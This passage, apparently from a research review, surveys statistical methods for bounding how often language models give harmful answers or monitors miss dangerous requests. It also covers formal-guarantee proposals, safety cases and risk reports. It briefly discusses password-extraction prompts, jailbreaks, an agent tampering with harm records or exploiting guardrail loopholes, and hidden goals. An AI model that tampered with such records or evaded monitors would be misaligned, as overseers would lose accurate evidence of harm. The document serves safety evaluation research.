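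Many calibration prompts produce no unsafe answer within any practical number of tries. Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Davidov and colleagues borrow their methods. Before sampling, they choose the probability of testing each prompt and the number of answers to draw if they test it. A prompt they test with probability one quarter counts four times in the correction, so it also represents similar prompts they skipped.

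With confidence 1 − δ over the data, the share of new prompts for which the minimum is correct is at least

90% − √((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n),

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest weight that any of them can have. With 20,000 calibration prompts, 95% confidence and the smallest possible γ of 1, the guaranteed share is about 87%. If γ is 10, it falls to about 72%. To reduce the subtracted term to 0.1 percentage points, the researchers would need about 21 million calibration prompts, even with γ = 1. The formula therefore can't support a guarantee for all but a few prompts in a million.

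The experiment tested the method by having Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, complete sentence openings from a public collection. An automated classifier determined which of the about 30 million answers were toxic. The minimum was correct for close to 90% of the test prompts.

The guarantee requires the calibration prompts and the new prompts to be independent draws from the same distribution, but answers to the same prompt may depend on one another. Like other overall guarantees, this one doesn't hold for a group of prompts that an operator selects based on their predictions, such as the ones that look safest.

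*Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of a catastrophic response over a distribution of whole conversations. Here too, the bound depends on which distribution the evaluator chooses.

### Extrapolating to the worst prompt

A test of 1,000 prompts probably won't include the most dangerous of the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how dangerous that prompt will be. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer, which provides information even if no harmful answer appears in the test. They then convert p to a score,

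ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. A straight line through these points predicts the scores of rarer prompts.

On this line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose it shrinks by a third:

| Prompts | Highest expected probability of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
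| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, offers some support for the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel type and that their ten highest scores lie far enough into the tail for the theory to apply.

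They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

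The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error was below two percentage points, so these errors mostly concerned very small probabilities. To save computation, the main tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled complete answers and looked for a keyword, with an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

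The forecast also helps to estimate the total risk across many prompts, which can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous.

None of these results is an upper bound. The method provides no confidence interval, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as a future improvement. If an operator relied on a forecast to meet a target of 0.1 misses a year, and the forecast was ten times too low, the operator would average one miss a year. The experiments also covered only deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, without distribution shift or users who adapt.

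### Training a model to be predictable

The forecast did much worse on the toxic prompts that Schwarzer and Niekum took from WildChat. They measured the probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast of the highest probability was too low.

They trace the error to several causes. A small test set gives noisy scores, which tend to make the forecast too high. The tail may curve away from the straight line in either direction. If the test set has no prompts of a rare, dangerous kind, the line describes only the other kinds and the forecast is too low.

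Their main language-model experiment reproduces this last problem. A model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts contain text optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no such prompts, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

A better forecasting formula can't help if common prompts carry no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model so that its common failures predict its rare ones. At each training step, they randomly split a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. Because a model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, their main method ignores any adjustment that would directly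 raise a prompt's risk score.

In the password game, training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The error is measured in orders of magnitude, and its typical size fell to about an eighth. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14. A gentler version of the training, which barely changed the model, cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

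Training against a score can make that score less informative. The password score measured only the first token of an answer, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later in the answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with 8,064 longer answers from each of their 4-billion-parameter models. The original model revealed the password in 388 of its answers and the trained model in none.

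But the training needs collections of prompts as large as the simulated deployment, and they must include the rare kind. The experiments tested new examples of the kinds of prompt that the model had trained on, so they don't show that a model becomes predictable on kinds of attack left out of training.

### Reaching the tail in steps

Sequential Monte Carlo breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use it to look for prompts that make a model write excessively long or repetitive answers. Their method, RareTrap, needs access only to the model's answers, not its weights.

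The procedure starts with 1,000 random prompts. The length of the 100th-longest answer becomes the first threshold, which a random prompt has about a 10% chance of exceeding. The procedure then makes random changes to the 100 prompts with the longest answers to produce 900 new ones, keeping a change only if the answer stays above the threshold. The longest tenth of the new collection sets the next threshold, and so on. Multiplying the shares of answers that pass the threshold at each step gives the probability of the final event.

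For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last collection, about a third of the answers reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or one in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 answers, whereas 3,700 ordinary random prompts would have produced only about one answer that long. At the same rate, an event with a probability of one in a million would take about 5,500 answers.

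Eshra and colleagues' estimates, averaged over five runs, agreed with direct sampling in the four cases they compared. They make no claim about the accuracy of much smaller probabilities. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the event. Length does this, but a model may refuse requests for a pathogen recipe until one particular wording succeeds, so there may be no intermediate scores.

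The researchers drew prompts from an artificial distribution by generating random numbers and converting them into 40 tokens using another language model's internal representation of words. When they used a different model for this conversion, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. They therefore describe the results as controlled measures for comparing models, not as rates to expect in real use.

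### Inputs of a kind nobody sampled

Rare answers and rare inputs are different problems. A developer can draw as many answers to a prompt as needed and often calculate the exact probability of each, but nobody can calculate the probability that a user will send a particular prompt.

Suppose a new kind of request makes up one in 100,000 dangerous requests and always gets past the monitor. It would cause 0.37 misses a year, well above the target of 0.1. A sample of 10,000 dangerous requests has a 90% chance of containing none of this kind. If it contains none, importance sampling would measure the chance of a harmful answer to each sampled request very precisely, but neither that nor a line through the sample's ten highest scores would reveal the new kind.

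The rule of three allows for rare kinds of request that the monitor would miss but that don't appear in the sample. If the monitor catches all 10,000 sampled requests, the upper bound on its miss rate is three in 10,000, at 95% confidence. That leaves room for thirty such kinds, each making up one in 100,000 requests, which is why the bound is so much weaker than the estimates from other methods. The rule assumes nothing about how the requests resemble one another, but it does need a representative sample.

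A slightly unrepresentative sample can ruin an extrapolation. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by a standard measure and still have very different worst cases if the deployment is large enough. Searching for dangerous inputs with an optimiser doesn't solve this. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others that do occur. An operator can't turn the results into a failure rate without knowing how often users would send the prompts the search finds.

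The operator could eventually collect the 1.1 million real requests needed, but by then the oldest would be 30 years old. This year's traffic also can't include a jailbreak that someone invents next year.

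## What safety claims can developers rest on such bounds today?

Some researchers want developers to release powerful AI systems only with a quantitative safety guarantee. Critics answer that any such guarantee is about a model of the world, and that nobody can check closely enough whether the model matches the world. Developers have so far relied on weaker evidence, mostly red-teaming results and expert judgement.

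### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a guarantee should have three parts. A world model predicts how the system's outputs will affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing time increases. For the delivery robot's filter, the world model is a deceleration of at least 1.5, the specification is that the robot must not hit the wall, and the proof about braking distances serves as the verifier.

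Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide this kind of assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers cite bridge building as a model of progress. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, co-author Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

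The proposal ranks world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide. A request classifier would rank low on both scales, because it has no explicit world model and applies a rule written in ordinary language. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that doing better for a chatbot would be hard. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and a rule against advice that the AI believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

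### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) replace the single world model with a list of theories. Each theory has a prior probability, which is updated by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory puts the probability of harm above a limit.

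A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory,

for every action and at every moment. This is an anytime-valid guarantee, and the data needn't be independent. The proof uses the same reasoning as the betting tests. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never grows on average, so the posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. As long as it stays above that level, it also exceeds α. Since the combined posterior can't be more than 1, the true theory remains in the plausible set.

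Suppose the delivery robot considers three theories that were equally likely before any tests. It now assesses a command to keep driving towards the wall:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of hitting the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes work as modelled | 90% | 0.1% |
| Brakes are worn | 9% | 2% |
| Floor is wet | 1% | 100% |

For 95% confidence, α must be below 1.67%. With α at 1.6%, the wet floor isn't plausible enough to count, so the bound is 2%. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.33%. The wet floor then counts, so the bound rises to 100% and the guardrail blocks the command.

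The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list and α to be small enough for that theory's prior. A realistic list would be enormous. If the true theory had a prior of one in a million, 95% confidence would require an α below five in 100 million, and any theory with a posterior of at least α could block an action by itself. The developer doesn't know which theory is true, so they have to guess a lower limit on its prior to choose α, much as they would have to guess a function's norm for a Gaussian-process bound.

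A second result doesn't need α but assumes independent data from one distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the theory with the highest product. With enough data, the probability of harm under that theory is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data required. In the robot example, this rule would pick the wet-floor theory and block the command.

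Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which exploded if a payout was too high. The payouts depended on one of 1,024 equally likely hidden patterns. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0. As α approached 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the probability of harm over all the theories. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires an α below about one in 20,000, which is at the cautious end of the range.

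Even with a perfect estimate of harm, developers must still choose how much risk to allow per action. If each action carries a 10% risk of explosion, the risk over a 25-step run is 93%.

The records of harm may also be wrong. A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when someone records it make the same predictions until the recording fails, so data can't tell them apart before then. An agent might therefore tamper with the records. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, both theories remain plausible until the first failure. The guardrail could then block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

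In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the posteriors, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in those estimates. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems, along with the risk that an agent learns to exploit loopholes in the estimator.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research programme, concerns the predictor itself. According to LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to build such a system, the paper argues from stated assumptions that the predictor would not develop hidden goals. LawZero calls this a formal case, not an absolute guarantee, and says it doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse or occasional honest mistakes.

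### Separate certificates for separate layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can certify an AI agent, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot directed by a language model. Before the robot moves, one layer checks that the plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the rules. Once sensor data arrives, a second checks that the surroundings are within the conditions for which the robot was certified. A third controls speed and force as the robot moves. The second and third layers each assume what the layer before them guarantees.

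These layers are not backups for one another. Each covers a different danger, so all three must work, and their failure probabilities add up. If they work with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%, the chance that all three work is at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 77%,

whether or not their failures are related. The chain rule gives an exact figure if someone can measure how often each layer works when the earlier ones have worked. With assumed values of 95%, 94% and 96%, the product is 85.7%.

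Bensalem and colleagues based the first three probabilities loosely on published results for similar components and chose the conditional ones for illustration. These values are inconsistent. Another exact formula gives 82.6% because it uses separate guesses about how often the layers fail together. The paper presents a further formula as a lower bound, but it gives 83.0%, which is above that exact value. This formula leaves out the chance that all three layers fail at once, so it is an upper bound.

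The paper calls its formulas targets for certification, not certificates ready for use. Nobody has a good way to estimate the probabilities, because each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones. Developers would also have to re-estimate all of them if they replaced the language model.

### Can anyone validate the world model?

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but this ruled out only certain faults in the program and didn't show that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

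Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that a DNA synthesis machine's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson responds that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022, he notes, covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also considers the necessary biological modeling far beyond the state of the art.

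In a comment published with Dickson's post, a reader objects that the proposals were narrower, such as a machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. That is a more realistic goal, because software can compare an order with a list. But the proof would cover only the listed pathogens, not new ones.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove a system safe, and it doesn't require complete data about the starting conditions. A runtime monitor can also compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to a backup controller when they don't match.

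Robust control uses this reasoning. It suits the delivery robot, but a chatbot's operator has no comparable limit on what users will do with an answer and usually doesn't see the result.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose including the world model's error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, establishing an ε that low takes about 300,000 independent steps without an error.

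They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans, an accurate world model must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous plan requires accurate predictions along one path, while a guarantee has to cover every path that could lead to harm. They reply more persuasively that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

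### Where the funding went

The main public test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have trained specialised AI systems for this purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to software tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann judged in the programme's revised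 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The first application is now cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall. An earlier American programme showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. Engineers can write an exact specification for much of this software, which avoids the hardest part of the critics' objection. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to build verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. A verified firewall would make some attacks harder, but it wouldn't bound the probability that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer.

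### What developers offer instead

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a hypothetical developer. Red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. A quantitative model then estimates how much misuse that effort would deter, and the developer updates the result during deployment.

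Suppose, as a simplified example, that red-teaming suggests finding a working strategy takes 570 hours, the lower limit compatible with the results for Anthropic's latest classifiers. The developer judges that 1,000 people a year might want to misuse the model, that 1% of them would persist for 570 hours, and that 1% of those would go on to cause a disaster. These numbers give an estimate of 0.1 disasters a year. Only the 570 hours comes from an experiment, and it describes the testers who took part. If each of the three judged numbers is three times too low, the true figure is 2.7 disasters a year. The estimate also fails if someone publishes a working strategy.

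No frontier developer seems to have published a statistical bound on the miss rate of a deployed monitor. Anthropic has published false-alarm rates and flaw counts, but these don't bound the miss rate.

Risk reports on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, rely even more on judgement. METR, which evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

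METR nevertheless found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples left out of the public version also suggested to METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable, so a developer that relies on it will eventually need better evidence about its safeguards.

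### What a usable claim must state

Ray proposes a minimum reporting standard for runtime safeguards on AI agents, and most of it applies to chatbot monitors too. A developer should first state which rules the safeguard enforces, which facts it can check exactly, and which information about a request's source it can trust.

The developer should also give the target miss rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, and not just an AUC.

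For an agent, the report should state whether the agent can tell that a call was blocked, and should compare runs of the same tasks with and without the safeguard. If blocking changes what the agent does next, the results apply only to the safeguard settings the developer tested, unless the developer has a model of how the agent reacts.

Any statistical guarantee needs a description of the calibration cases, the reason for treating them as exchangeable with cases in deployment, and the largest rise in the miss rate an attacker could cause. To turn the resulting rates into a risk, a reader also needs the number of dangerous requests and the harm one miss could do, which Ray's list doesn't include.

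Suppose the operator with 500 dangerous examples chose the high-confidence threshold, which missed one of them. The operator could claim with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of requests like those examples, and could report the false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic. If hired testers wrote the examples, the operator should say so and add that nobody has shown that real dangerous requests resemble them. The operator should also state that it has no verified limit on how far an attacker could raise the miss rate by rewording a request.
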